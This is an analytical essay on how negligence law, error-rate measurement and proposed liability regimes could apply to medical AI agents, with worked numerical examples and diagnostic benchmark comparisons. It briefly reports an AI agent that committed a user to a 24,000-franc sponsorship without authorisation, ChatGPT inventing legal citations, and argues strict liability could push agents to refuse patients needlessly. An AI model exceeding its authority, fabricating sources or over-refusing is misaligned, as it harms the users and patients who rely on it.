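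The 1.0% is also not an error rate for doctors, because the study counted only negligence that caused an injury. A physician who ignored a recorded allergy without harming the patient does not appear in the figure. The figure is not current either. MDedge's *Adverse events reported in one-quarter of inpatient admissions* describes a later study that found at least one adverse event in nearly 25% of 2,809 admissions to 11 hospitals. That study used a broader definition and different methods, so the increase does not mean that hospitals became almost seven times as dangerous.

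### Judges of negligence often disagree

To turn the standard of care into an error rate, experts could review a sample of cases and count those that fell below the standard. The Harvard researchers did this for injuries, and had a second team review 318 records again to check how reliable the judgements were. The two teams agreed about negligence in 93% of these records, but in nearly all the records where they agreed, neither team had found any. One team found negligence in 13 records and the other in 16, and they agreed on only four.

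The usual correction for this is a statistic called kappa, which is 0 when two reviewers agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Two reviewers who each find negligence in about 5% of records would agree about 91% of the time even if they picked the records at random. The observed agreement of 93% is slightly higher, and kappa was only 0.24. For judgments of whether an adverse event had occurred at all, kappa was 0.61.

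Brennan and colleagues give some reasons for a less pessimistic reading. Only two teams took part in this check, and kappa rose to 0.49 when they counted any evidence of negligence instead of requiring reviewers to think it more likely than not. The two reviews also produced similar totals, so a rate can be roughly right even if reviewers disagree about which cases belong in it. That may be good enough for comparing hospitals, but it is much less reassuring if a professional or an AI agent can be removed from a job for a single serious error.

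### Why lawsuits are a poor way to count errors

Counting malpractice claims would be cheaper, but it would miss most negligent injuries. *Relation between Malpractice Claims and Adverse Events Due to Negligence* (Localio, Lawthers and Brennan, 1991) matched the Harvard records with New York's malpractice claims. Of the 280 patients injured by negligence, eight filed a claim. After the sample was weighted to represent the whole state, the estimated rate was 1.53%. The estimate is uncertain because there were so few cases, but the top of its 95% confidence interval is only 3.2%.

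Across the state there were 7.6 negligent injuries for every claim, but the share of negligently injured patients who sued was closer to the lower figure than to one in eight, because most of the claims in the sample came from patients whose injuries the reviewers had not judged negligent. Counting claims would therefore miss nearly all the negligent injuries and include many cases that may not have been negligent. If a company reported "no lawsuits in 100,000 prescriptions", we would learn very little about its error rate.

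Trials do little to correct this. Peters reviews research in which doctors won about half of the jury trials that independent medical experts thought the patient should have won. Doctors also won 80 to 90% of the trials in which the experts considered the patient's case weak. Juries therefore respond to the evidence but tend to give the doctor the benefit of the doubt.

A deeper obstacle to deriving an error limit from malpractice law is the law's purpose. Malpractice courts decide who should bear the cost of an injury, and leave licensing bodies and employers to decide who may keep practising. If the standard of care were an error limit, it would permit any number of mistakes made with proper care but no careless ones. Yet a surgeon who loses a malpractice case normally pays compensation through an insurer and goes back to work.

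### Beginners and the duty to ask

English law mostly holds beginners to the same standard as experienced people. In *Nettleship v. Weston* (1971), a learner driver hit a lamp post on her third lesson and broke her instructor's kneecap. The Court of Appeal held her to the standard of a competent, experienced driver. Lord Denning said that a learner's "incompetent best is not good enough". A pedestrian runs the same risk whoever is driving, and Denning noted that drivers have to carry insurance. But the court halved the instructor's damages because he had been sharing control of the car.

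The same court applied this thinking to hospitals in *Wilsher v. Essex Area Health Authority* (1986). A junior doctor in a special care baby unit put a catheter into a premature baby's vein instead of an artery, so the monitor gave misleadingly low oxygen readings and staff gave the baby too much oxygen. The junior had asked a more senior doctor, the registrar, to check his work, but the registrar missed the mistake on the X-ray and later made the same one himself. The baby became nearly blind.

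A majority of the court held that the standard depends on the post, not the person who fills it. Patients in a specialist unit are entitled to the competence that its posts require, however experienced the doctor on duty is. Even so, the junior was not negligent, because he had asked his senior, the registrar, to check, but the registrar was negligent. The House of Lords later ordered a new trial on causation because excess oxygen was only one of several possible causes of the blindness.

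The dissenting judge, Browne-Wilkinson, who later decided *Bolitho*, thought it unfair to blame young doctors for lacking experience they could get only by doing the job. He thought the law should judge them by the skill they actually had, and that the health authority might itself be liable if it had staffed the unit badly. The majority's rule is better for patients, who can't choose who is on duty, and it still gives junior doctors a fair way to meet the standard, though his objection is reasonable where blame is concerned.

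A junior doctor can make fewer errors by recognising when a case is too difficult and getting help. Suppose one case in ten is hard, and a junior working alone gets 20% of hard cases wrong, while a senior gets 2% wrong. Ignoring errors in easy cases, the junior working alone makes an error in 2% of all cases (10% × 20%). If the junior recognises nine in ten of the hard cases and hands them over, the error rate falls to 0.38%, with 0.2% from the hard cases the junior kept and 0.18% from those the senior handled. If the junior recognises only half, it is 1.1%. Two juniors with the same medical skill can therefore have error rates that differ almost threefold because one is better at knowing when to ask for help.

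This is why a competence test that never lets the candidate ask for help is incomplete. Asking for help can excuse a doctor in court, but it protects the patient only if the person who answers catches the mistake. In *Wilsher*, the junior avoided liability because he had asked the registrar to check his work, but the registrar missed the mistake and the baby still received too much oxygen.

### The Hand formula

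Negligence law does contain one idea that produces numbers. Learned Hand, the judge in the tugboat case, set it out in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). A barge carrying flour had broken loose in New York harbour and sunk while its attendant was away, and the court had to decide whether the owner should have kept someone on board. Hand's answer was to compare the burden of the precaution (B) with the probability of the accident (P) multiplied by the loss it would cause (L). Leaving out the precaution is negligent if

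B < P × L.

In *Helling*, the court's figure for P was one in 25,000. If we assume that the eye test cost $10 and value the loss of sight at $1,000,000, P × L is $40, which is more than the cost of the test, so failing to offer it is negligent. If we value the loss at $200,000, P × L is only $8, and the doctors were right not to test.

The calculation so far assumes that testing would prevent every case of blindness. If the test finds 80% of cases and treatment then saves the patient's sight in three quarters of them, it prevents 60% of the loss, worth $24 per patient. The burden also includes more than the price of the test, because a high reading requires further tests to confirm or rule out glaucoma, as a separate opinion in *Helling v. Carey* notes. If 2% of healthy patients have a high reading and each follow-up costs $500, that adds nearly $10 per patient, for a total of about $20.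 Testing is still barely worthwhile, but it would not be at a false alarm rate of 5%. The court did no such calculation, and the dollar figures here are invented, but they show that whether a test is worthwhile can depend on facts that a judge may leave out when calling it cheap and harmless.

A deployer can use the same method to decide when to pay for a human check. Suppose a physician's review of a prescription renewal costs $10, the physician catches 60% of the agent's serious errors, and each serious error causes $50,000 of harm on average. The expected benefit of a review is then $30,000 (0.6 × $50,000) times the serious error rate, which exceeds $10 if the agent makes more than one serious error per 3,000 renewals. If the agent booked restaurants instead, and a mistake cost perhaps $50, the same check would be worthwhile only if the agent got more than a third of its bookings wrong.

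The formula does supply an error rate, but it is the rate at which one particular precaution becomes worth its cost, not a limit on how often the agent may be wrong. If review cost $1,000 and nothing cheaper worked, the formula would not require review until the agent made a serious error in one renewal out of 30, although an agent with an error rate just below that would hardly be fit for the job. One can also treat not using the agent as a precaution, with a burden equal to whatever people lose by doing without it.

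To use the formula, someone also has to put a price on blindness and decide whether a large loss to one patient is no worse than small costs spread over thousands of others. Hand admitted in a later case, *Moisan v. Loftus* (1949), that losses are hard to estimate and that statistics on probability are never available. The deployer of an AI agent could collect such statistics by logging every decision and having experts judge a sample.

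Where such records exist, the deployer should calculate error rates separately for different groups of patients. Suppose 10% of renewals are for patients on blood thinners, and the agent makes a serious error in one in 500 of those but only one in 20,000 of the rest. Its overall rate is about one in 4,100, which is below the one in 3,000 at which a $10 review prevents as much expected harm as it costs. Based on that average, the physician would review nothing. But reviewing a blood thinner renewal prevents $60 of expected harm, while reviewing any other renewal prevents only $1.50, so the physician should review only the blood thinner renewals.

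## How would a professional standard of care apply to an AI agent?

An injured patient can't sue an AI agent, because the law does not treat software as a person. A court instead has to judge the developer, the deployer, and any clinician who relied on the agent. Legal scholars disagree about what standard to use. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that experts see few established precedents on how AI might change malpractice liability in fields such as radiology. Slides from the State of Utah describe liability and any emerging standard of care for AI as unsettled.

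One of the closest cases is an Alabama lawsuit over a death, which involved software that screened for heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its licence agreement left final medical decisions to doctors (Bettelheim, 2026, *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*), so the outcome did not depend on how often the software was wrong.

To compare the scholars' proposals, suppose a company takes as much care as its competitors in training and testing a prescription renewal agent, and adds the usual safety checks. The agent still gets 3% of renewals wrong, or 300 in 10,000. Most of these errors do no lasting harm, but six patients suffer injuries costing $50,000 each. Two took blood thinners and had told the agent about unusual bruising, but it renewed their prescriptions anyway. Three had failing kidneys, which showed up in blood tests the agent couldn't access. The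 sixth patient's renewal was a close decision that many competent physicians would also have got wrong.

### Custom among AI developers

*AI Malpractice* (Choi, 2024) argues that courts should examine how developers work instead of treating the finished system as a closed box. If AI development counted as a profession in the legal sense, a jury could ask only whether the developer had departed from customary practice. This standard would allow a range of practices above a minimum level of competence. Choi would treat an occupation as a profession if its work requires subjective judgement, those judgements carry a high risk of bad outcomes, and society depends on the service.

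Choi thinks AI development clearly meets only the conditions about judgement and risk. Developers choose learning algorithms, settings and training data partly by trial and error, and even competent work produces systems that sometimes cause harm. But in 2024 he did not think AI was an essential service yet, so society would lose little if the threat of lawsuits made companies offer less of it. For now he prefers strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm its product causes even if nobody was careless. Later, courts could use customary care where experts still disagree about good practice, and ordinary reasonable care where they have agreed on baseline standards.

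Under strict liability, the company in the example would pay for all six injuries. Under customary care it would probably pay for none, because it did what its competitors do. The 3% error rate would matter only indirectly, for instance if a test that most developers run would have revealed the problem with blood thinners.

Rebecca Crootof, who reviewed Choi's article for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, also prefers strict liability for now. She uses OpenAI to show how lenient a customary care standard could be. In March 2023 the company described several kinds of harm its model could cause and how it had tried to reduce them. A jury applying a reasonable care standard could find those attempts inadequate, or decide that OpenAI should have released the model less widely. Under customary care, OpenAI could answer that it was already doing more than most similar companies.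 The tugboat owner in *The T.J. Hooper* made much the same argument about radios, and lost because the court did not treat custom as decisive.

Crootof also asks whether courts must apply one standard to everything a developer does. When a pharmacist accidentally dispenses the wrong drug, courts sometimes apply the ordinary standard, because avoiding that mistake takes no professional judgement. A court could likewise defer to custom on how a company selects training data, but not on whether it remembered to install a safety update.

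She also worries that an early ruling could be hard to reverse, because judges choose the standard and their choice becomes precedent. This is a serious problem when the choice depends on whether AI is "essential". A renewal agent may already be essential to a patient who can't get an appointment, but an agent that books restaurants may never be.

### Ordinary tort law with refinements

Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, doubts that AI needs a new liability regime. Tort law, which compensates people for wrongful harm, already covers negligence and defective products. Herbosch's economic analysis treats AI agents as largely similar to traditional products, though their complexity and opacity call for some adjustments. Malpractice courts already face cases where they can't tell whether better treatment would have helped, which is Herbosch's reply to critics who often argue that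 nobody can prove an unpredictable system caused an injury. In *Wilsher*, for example, excess oxygen was only one possible cause of a baby's blindness.

As one refinement, he classifies inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. In American product law, a manufacturing defect makes an item worse than its maker intended, like a crack in one bottle. The maker is liable for that bottle even if the maker was careful. A design defect affects every bottle, and the injured person usually must show that the maker could reasonably have chosen a safer design.

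The distinction would decide how much the careful company pays. If the agent ignored bruising because its training data included too few patients who reported bleeding, the company would be liable for those two injuries despite its care. The kidney injuries resulted from the design decision to run the agent on pharmacy records alone. The company would be liable for them only if it had a reasonable way to obtain the blood tests. In this example it had none, so it would not pay for them.

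The difficulty is deciding when data is inadequate. More data usually removes a few more errors, so a patient's lawyer could blame almost any error on data that the company didn't collect. To prevent that, a court applying the rule would need a standard for how well a properly trained agent performs, which is very like a competence threshold.

### Safeguards in the design

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, proposes a "Reasonable Agent Standard" based on specific safety features. In one of the cases behind it, Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000). He said he couldn't pay, and after the organisers threatened to bar him, he paid nearly €4,000 to attend. Yao argues that Heyneman authorised the goal but not this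 way of reaching it, so liability may fall on the companies that let the agent make such commitments without a spending cap or a confirmation step.

A developer would meet the standard by building an agent with these features:

- Before any high-risk action, the agent describes what it will do and asks for confirmation. An action is high-risk if it is irreversible, affects other people, or has significant financial or legal consequences.
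- When someone might rely on its advice for an important decision, the agent shows its sources and how uncertain it is.
- During long tasks, the agent checks that it is still pursuing what the user asked for.
- The agent keeps tamper-evident records of its actions and the user's approvals. If records are missing, a court can hold that against the company that controlled them.

The requirement to show sources would have mattered in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which a New York court sanctioned lawyers for citing decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Under Yao's approach, the developer might be liable if its interface had presented the invented decisions as real cases it had looked up. If the interface had labelled them as unverified and told the lawyers to check a legal database, the lawyers would bear most of the blame. Yao also notes that California's AB 316 already stops companies from escaping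 liability merely by arguing that their AI system acted autonomously.

The careful company would meet this standard if its agent had all these features, whether the agent erred in 3% of cases or 0.3%. Yao considers this an advantage, because most judges and jurors lack the machine learning expertise to decide whether an AI's outputs were reasonable, but they can find out whether a confirmation step exists. That argument is weak for medical decisions, because a physician can judge whether a renewal was right without knowing how the agent works. Physicians judged hospital records in the same way in the Harvard study, though they may disagree about negligence.

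A confirmation step also works only if the person confirming can recognise a mistake. Heyneman would surely have noticed a $31,000 sponsorship. A patient can confirm that they want more blood pressure tablets, but not that their kidneys can still clear the drug. Yao acknowledges that users may get into the habit of approving everything, and that nobody has yet compared the framework with court outcomes. The records would be valuable under any standard, because nobody could discover the 3% error rate without them.

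### The decision itself

A court could also ignore the design and judge what the agent did. Choi cites a proposal by the legal scholar Ryan Abbott that tort law should "treat AI like a person" and examine its actions. The court would then ask whether a competent physician might have made the same decision. A physician who renewed a blood thinner despite reported bruising would be negligent, so the company would be liable however carefully it had trained the agent. It would also be liable for the kidney injuries if a competent physician would have looked at the blood tests first. The company would avoid liability only for the close call. English courts similarly hold junior doctors to the standard of the post they fill.

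| Approach | Injuries the company pays for | Cost per renewal |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | 6 | $30 |
| Each decision judged as a physician's | 5 | $25 |
| Ordinary tort law, with inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect | 2 | $10 |
| Customary care among developers | 0 | $0 |
| Reasonable Agent Standard | 0 | $0 |

None of these approaches forbids an error rate of 3%, but the company's incentive to reduce it differs greatly between them. Suppose better training data would prevent the two blood thinner injuries at a cost of $6 per renewal. Under the approaches in the top three rows, the company would buy the data because it would save $10 per renewal. Under customary care, it would save nothing unless its competitors had already bought such data, so customary care could stay poor for years.

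Strict liability has a drawback too, because it gives a company a reason to make its agent refuse more patients. The company pays for every traceable injury, and patients can trace an injury to a wrong approval more easily than to a wrong refusal. The patients it refuses might go without medicine they need and never sue.

### When not using AI becomes negligent

These proposals all concern harm from using AI, but a hospital might also be liable for not using it. In *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (2019), Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau predicted that once AI is demonstrably better than physicians at a kind of diagnosis, malpractice law will require hospitals to use it. The new restatement makes that outcome more plausible in the United States than a strict custom rule would, since it lets a jury find a common practice obsolete.

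A physician who overrides the AI would then be taking a large legal risk. Suppose the AI gets 3% of yes-or-no diagnoses wrong, the physician gets 5% wrong, and their errors are independent. They disagree in 7.7% of cases: the physician alone is right in 2.85% (3% × 95%) and the AI alone in 4.85% (97% × 5%), so the AI is right in 63% of disagreements. A physician who always defers to it for fear of a lawsuit gives up 285 correct objections in every 10,000 cases, but always overriding it brings the error rate back up to 5%. Overriding reduces errors only if the physician is right in more than half of the cases they choose to override, perhaps because they know something the AI doesn't.

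Froomkin and colleagues also fear a gradual loss of expertise. If hospitals need fewer human diagnosticians, they will train fewer, and later AI systems will learn mostly from records of earlier systems' decisions. If an AI consistently misread a set of symptoms and every physician treated patients accordingly, the records might contain nothing to suggest a different diagnosis. This danger is smaller where a biopsy or another independent test later shows the correct diagnosis.

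Their remedy is to make meaningful participation by physicians part of the standard of care. They admit this would be expensive, because hospitals would pay for both the machine and the physician. It could also lead to deaths if physicians overrode the AI mostly when it was right, so the case for it depends on how well physicians judge when to override the AI.

### How mock jurors treat disagreement with AI

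Experiments suggest that physicians have reason to fear disagreeing with an AI even before courts require its use. Michael Bernstein, a radiology researcher at Brown University, and his colleagues asked people to act as jurors in invented malpractice cases. The first study, published in *NEJM AI*, had more than 1,300 participants, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025).

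In one case, a radiologist missed a brain bleed on a scan and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) reports how 652 adults judged the case. 56.3% sided with the patient when no AI was involved, compared with 72.9% when an AI had flagged the bleed and the radiologist disagreed. In another case, a patient died of a missed lung cancer, and Bettelheim reports that 78.7% sided with the patient when the AI had flagged the cancer.

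Telling jurors about the AI's mistakes helped the radiologist. In the brain bleed case, 48.8% sided with the patient when they learned that half of the AI's flags were false alarms, down from 72.9% when they weren't told. The researchers tested at least four versions of this case, so the groups averaged at most about 160 people. The drop from 72.9% is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference between 48.8% and the 56.3% without AI could easily be.

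The false alarm rate may have reassured the jurors more than it should have. If one scan in twenty shows a bleed, and half of the AI's flags are correct, a flag makes a bleed ten times as likely, which would be a good reason to look again. But a radiologist who has to clear many false alarms will sometimes dismiss a real one without being careless. Jurors would need both the error rate and an explanation of what it means.

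A later study in *Nature Health* varied how the radiologist worked. When the radiologist read the scan only once, after the AI had already flagged the bleed, 75% of jurors thought the radiologist was at fault for missing it, according to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*. The figure fell to 53% when the radiologist read the scan twice, once before seeing the flag and once after, according to Nonalgorithmic. The radiologist missed the same bleed in both cases, so jurors gave considerable credit for the extra care. But reading every scan twice takes up some of the time AI is supposed to save.

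The participants read short summaries, without the lawyers, witnesses and group deliberation of a real trial. Their verdicts are therefore better evidence of how AI changes perceptions of blame than of how often radiologists would lose in court.

In November 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' group, called for laws to protect physicians from liability when they use an AI product as intended and it injures a patient. Bettelheim reports that the AMA would hold AI companies responsible, along with hospitals or insurers that require the use of a harmful product. Bruce (2026) reports in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* that the framework also targets indemnification clauses in AI companies' contracts. Such clauses can make one party pay for claims against the other.

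Shielding physicians from liability would leave some patients without compensation if they couldn't prove a case against the AI company. Michelle Mello, a professor of law and medicine, warns that lawyers will struggle to prove that a poor system caused harm if nobody can explain how it works, so it may attract fewer lawsuits than a better system that is easy to understand (Stanford HAI, *Who's at Fault when AI Fails in Health Care?*, 2024).

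### Utah's draft law

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy published a draft law that deals with several of these problems on 24 November 2026. The draft, "Clinical Artificial Intelligence Governance", is for the 2027 legislative session, and the office has asked for feedback. As Nonalgorithmic describes it, the draft divides clinical AI into three classes according to what a system does before a clinician decides:

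- An assistive system drafts notes or suggests diagnoses, and takes no clinical action until a licensed provider makes an affirmative decision.
- A directive system acts first, following a written protocol approved in advance, and a provider reviews the action afterwards.
- An integrated autonomous system makes a diagnosis, treats a patient or issues a prescription with no meaningful review by a clinician.

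Companies could run directive and autonomous systems only under a regulatory mitigation agreement, a temporary contract like the one Doctronic has with the state. The agreement could reduce a fine or give the company time to fix a violation, but it could not waive malpractice liability.

For a review to be meaningful, a licensed provider must evaluate "the specific output for the specific individual" before it reaches the patient, and must have the authority to change or reject it. The draft excludes five practices:

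- checking only a sample of outputs
- reviewing outputs only once patients have received them
- verifying merely that the software worked or that nobody left part of a form blank
- letting an output go ahead unless a clinician stops it
- relying on a clinician whose workload, schedule or lack of information makes it impossible to judge each output properly

Under these rules, a clinician could count as making the decisions only by reviewing every case before the decision was released, and even that might not be enough. A physician who approved 480 renewals in an eight-hour day would have one minute for each. Checking samples or past decisions would still be a good way to measure an agent's error rate, but a company could not use it to claim that a clinician was making the decisions.

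The draft would also stop courts from treating using AI, or choosing not to use it, as a breach of the standard of care in itself. This would weaken the pressure that Froomkin and colleagues predicted. The draft would also bar hospitals from making the use of an AI tool a condition of employment.

A court would presume that a clinician who acted on a wrong output had met the standard of care, but only if the system had shown nothing that could reasonably have revealed the error. The patient could rebut this presumption by showing that a reasonable provider would have caught the mistake. Hospitals and developers would get no such protection, and a patient could still sue them over how they chose, configured or monitored the system.

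By itself, the presumption could reward companies for showing clinicians very little information. A screen that displays only pharmacy records, for example, will not reveal that a patient's kidneys are failing. The rule about meaningful review seems to prevent this, because a clinician with too little information cannot review meaningfully, and the system may then fall into one of the more strictly regulated classes.

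The presumption, as Nonalgorithmic describes it, covers clinicians who follow a wrong output but not those who wrongly reject a correct one, so it would not help the radiologist in the mock trials. This would give physicians another reason to defer to the AI when they disagree with it.

If a system acted before a clinician reviewed its output, the law would treat whoever controls it as a health care provider, and patients could sue them for malpractice. Those in control would include the developer and anyone able to deploy, configure or disable the system, and a patient could recover the full amount from any one of them. The company with the 3% error rate could expect to pay for about five of its six injuries if juries compared each decision with a competent physician's. If juries instead compared the company's design and monitoring with those of other companies, it might pay for none. Nonalgorithmic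 points out that juries would decide case by case what a reasonable provider would have done.

Before using a tool, hospitals would have to find out how it was built and how well it performs. This may become harder from 28 December 2026, when a federal rule will stop requiring certified health record systems to disclose this information for their predictive tools. A jury that doesn't know an AI's error rate may assume it is nearly always right.

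Any numerical limit would have to come from the agreement between the company and the state. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a company may propose its own safety benchmarks, but the AI office and the agency that regulates the activity must both approve them. The officials have no accepted figure to start from. In *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026), Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, asks whether 95%, 80% or 70% accuracy would be good enough for a system that detects sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and answers that nobody knows.

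## Should AI agents have to match human professionals?

Regulators who don't know whether to require 70% or 95% accuracy could instead compare the agent with a person. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an AI system should perform "at least as well as a human would in the same situation".

Reed and colleagues, whose research Microsoft funded, propose a human standard for AI agents as a workable start that regulators can change later. Their argument starts from rules that require something like reasonable care. Judges can imagine what they would have done in a person's position, but they can't do that for software. Most jobs also have no agreed measure of performance, so doctors judge doctors and academics judge academics. Under a human standard, the same peers can judge the agent, and the public already accepts that level of risk. Businesses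 would face a familiar risk too, since every employer knows that an employee might go rogue. Where people can measure performance objectively, as in reading medical scans, regulators could set a minimum at the human level and raise it as AI improves.

The comparison with employees is the weakest part of this argument. Reed and colleagues themselves describe agents as less predictable than staff, because agents don't reach decisions the way people do and can't reliably explain them. Thousands of companies may also use the same agent, whereas an employee who goes rogue works at only one.

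Whether an agent meets the standard also depends on what "the same situation" means. A physician given only a renewal agent's pharmacy records would miss the same problems, so the agent would pass. But a physician doing the whole job could look up recent blood tests or phone the patient. The standard protects patients only if it includes the information a competent person would have found.

### Which human?

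Suppose the best physician in a region makes 5 serious errors in 10,000 prescription renewals, the average physician makes 20, and the least competent one who still meets the legal standard makes 60. Suppose also that of every 10,000 patients who run out of medicine because they can't get an appointment, 100 come to serious harm. An agent that makes 40 serious errors in 10,000 renewals is worse than the best and average physicians, but better than the least competent one and better than no physician at all.

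Requiring the agent to match the best physician would be odd, because hardly any patients see that physician and the others are still allowed to practice. Malpractice law requires only competence, which a below-average doctor can have. But that standard allows weak doctors to practice partly because each of them treats a limited number of patients. If an agent at a weak doctor's level replaced every physician in the region, serious errors would triple, from 20 to 60 in 10,000.

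An average is safer, since replacing everyone with an average agent would leave the total unchanged. Its less obvious flaw is that the human average changes once agents take over some of the work. Suppose physicians get 1% of easy cases and 10% of hard cases wrong, and 90 cases in 100 are easy. Their overall error rate is 1.9%. If an agent takes 80 of the easy cases, the physicians keep ten easy and ten hard ones, and their error rate rises to 5.5% even though they are as good as before. A regulator who then required the agent to match "the average physician" would let it get 5.5% of easy cases wrong, compared with 1% for physicians. Regulators therefore have to compare agents and physicians on the same cases.

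The most relevant comparison for an individual client is with the help they could actually get. Reed and colleagues accept this in a footnote, which says that where specialists are scarce, society might accept a diagnostic AI slightly worse than the average specialist if patients get a diagnosis much sooner. I think this is the right comparison in principle, but it is easy to abuse. A clinic could introduce a mediocre agent for patients who have no doctor and then dismiss its doctors. The lower threshold should therefore apply only to clients who would otherwise get no help, and somebody has to check that this is true of them.

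The relevant human comparison may also be a team. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) ask whether to compare AI with individual physicians or with a whole hospital of generalists and specialists. A family doctor who suspects a rare cancer isn't expected to identify it alone, because referring the patient to an oncologist is part of doing the job well.

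### How often professionals are wrong

Any of these comparisons needs a human error rate, and for most jobs nobody has measured one. Medicine is an exception, though the figures are hard to compare.

Singh, Meyer and Thomas (2014), in *The frequency of diagnostic errors in outpatient care*, estimated that about 5% of US adults, or 12 million people, experience an outpatient diagnostic error each year. They combined three studies in which physicians reviewed medical records, including those of patients who had unexpectedly returned soon after an appointment. They counted only missed opportunities, where the record contained evidence that should have led to an earlier or different diagnosis. *DxDirector*, a paper about an AI diagnostic system, cites earlier work that put the misdiagnosis rate in clinical practice at close to 20%. These figures don't necessarily conflict, because the first is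 a share of adults per year and the second is a share of diagnoses. Reviewers who count only missed opportunities will also find fewer errors than those who count every wrong diagnosis.

*National Performance Benchmarks for Modern Screening Digital Mammography* (Lehman et al., 2017) matched nearly 1.7 million American mammograms with later cancer diagnoses. Radiologists flagged 86.9% of the cancers and cleared 88.9% of the women without cancer. If six women in 1,000 have cancer, the radiologists miss about one of them and recall about 110 healthy women. Their error rate is 11%, nearly all of it false alarms. A program that cleared everyone would have an error rate of only 0.6%, but it would miss all six cancers.

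Prescribing is closer to what Doctronic's agent does. In a study for Britain's General Medical Council, Avery and colleagues (2012) had pharmacists review patients' records at 15 English general practices. The pharmacists found errors in about 5% of 6,048 prescriptions, counting failures to order a necessary blood test as well as wrong drugs or doses. About one prescription in 550 contained a severe error. For dispensing, Flynn, Barker and Carnahan (2003) sent observers to 50 American pharmacies to compare filled prescriptions with the prescribers' orders. The observers found 77 errors in 4,481 prescriptions (1.7%), and five of those errors were clinically important.

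Each method has a bias. Observers see mistakes that never reach a record, but pharmacists may take more care when someone is watching. Reviewers of old records know that something went wrong later, which can make a reasonable decision look careless. The figures are also old, and software that warns about dangerous drug combinations may have changed error rates since.

A company whose agent gets 3% of renewals wrong could truthfully advertise an error rate below the 5% for English general practice. The comparison would be misleading if the company didn't count missing blood tests as errors, or if its agent made severe errors in more than one in 550 prescriptions. A fair comparison would give physicians and the agent the same renewals and have the same experts judge both sets of decisions without knowing who made them.

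### Microsoft's diagnostic test

In October 2026, *Science* published a Microsoft study comparing physicians with the company's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO. Most earlier comparisons used multiple-choice questions. Dominic King of Microsoft AI objected that "no patient ever came to see me with a nice summary", according to The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026).

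In an earlier version of the test, Nori and colleagues turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulations. The physician or AI system started with two or three sentences about the patient, and could then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A separate language model held the case file and revealed each finding only on request. If someone ordered a test that the patient's real doctors never ran, the model invented a result that fit the case, because answering "not available" would have hinted that the test was the wrong one to order.

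Another model grades the diagnosis from 1 to 5. A 4 or 5 counts as correct and means that treatment would stay largely the same. Physicians who graded a sample of the diagnoses mostly agreed with the model, with a kappa of 0.70 for the AI system's diagnoses and 0.87 for the physicians'. Both are far higher than the kappa of 0.24 for agreement on negligence in the Harvard study of hospital records.

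MAI-DxO makes one language model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of likely diagnoses, one picks tests, one argues against the leading theory, one objects to wasteful spending and one checks the panel's work. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. Without the panel, the same model investigated antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and other tests at a total cost of $3,431, and got the diagnosis wrong. The panel first asked whether the patient had swallowed hand sanitiser, and reached the right diagnosis for $795.

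In the 2026 results, MAI-DxO diagnosed 83% of the difficult cases correctly, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians scored 22% on their own and 36% with textbooks and online references. On a second set of more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%.

These differences are large, but some of the physicians' disadvantage came from the test. Giving them references raised their score by 14 points, and the study did not include specialist teams. The 2025 version barred physicians from looking anything up, and all 21 participants were generalists. They averaged 19.9%, and the best scored 41%. A "human level" threshold on these cases could therefore be anywhere from about 20% to well above 41%, depending on which physicians are tested and what they may use. MAI-DxO would pass at any level the researchers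 measured.

The human score depends even more on which cases are chosen. *Artificial intelligence vs. emergency physicians* found that physicians were correct in 92% of its emergency cases. *Large Language Models for Rare Disease Diagnosis at the Undiagnosed Diseases Network* used 90 cases in which patients had typically gone more than seven years without a diagnosis, and clinical review solved 5.6% of them.

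Researchers from Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston graded an OpenAI model on real emergency department cases at three points between a patient's arrival and admission, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026). Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) gives the scores, which count nearly correct diagnoses as successes.

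| Cases | Physicians correct | AI correct |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency cases in *Artificial intelligence vs. emergency physicians* | 92% | 97–99% |
| Real emergency patients in Boston (Semafor) | 55% | 67% |
| Microsoft's typical emergency cases (EconoTimes) | 47% | 80% |
| Microsoft's difficult cases, physicians with references (EconoTimes) | 36% | 83% |
| Long-undiagnosed patients (*Large Language Models for Rare Disease Diagnosis*) | 5.6% | 10–13% |

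The AI systems scored higher than the clinicians in every row, but the last row shows why matching humans isn't enough. The model there beat the clinicians despite being right in only 13% of cases. It could be very useful for suggesting diseases that a specialist should test for, but nobody should let it start treatment by itself.

Microsoft's simulations also leave out much of a doctor's work. The model that holds the case file answers in clear clinical language, whereas real patients forget things, ramble or lie. None of the 304 difficult cases involved a healthy patient, so Nori and colleagues couldn't measure how often the system raises false alarms on healthy people. False alarms matter in ordinary clinics. If one patient in 1,000 has a certain rare disease, a system that detects 90% of those patients but flags 1% of everyone else raises about 11 false alarms for each real case it finds.

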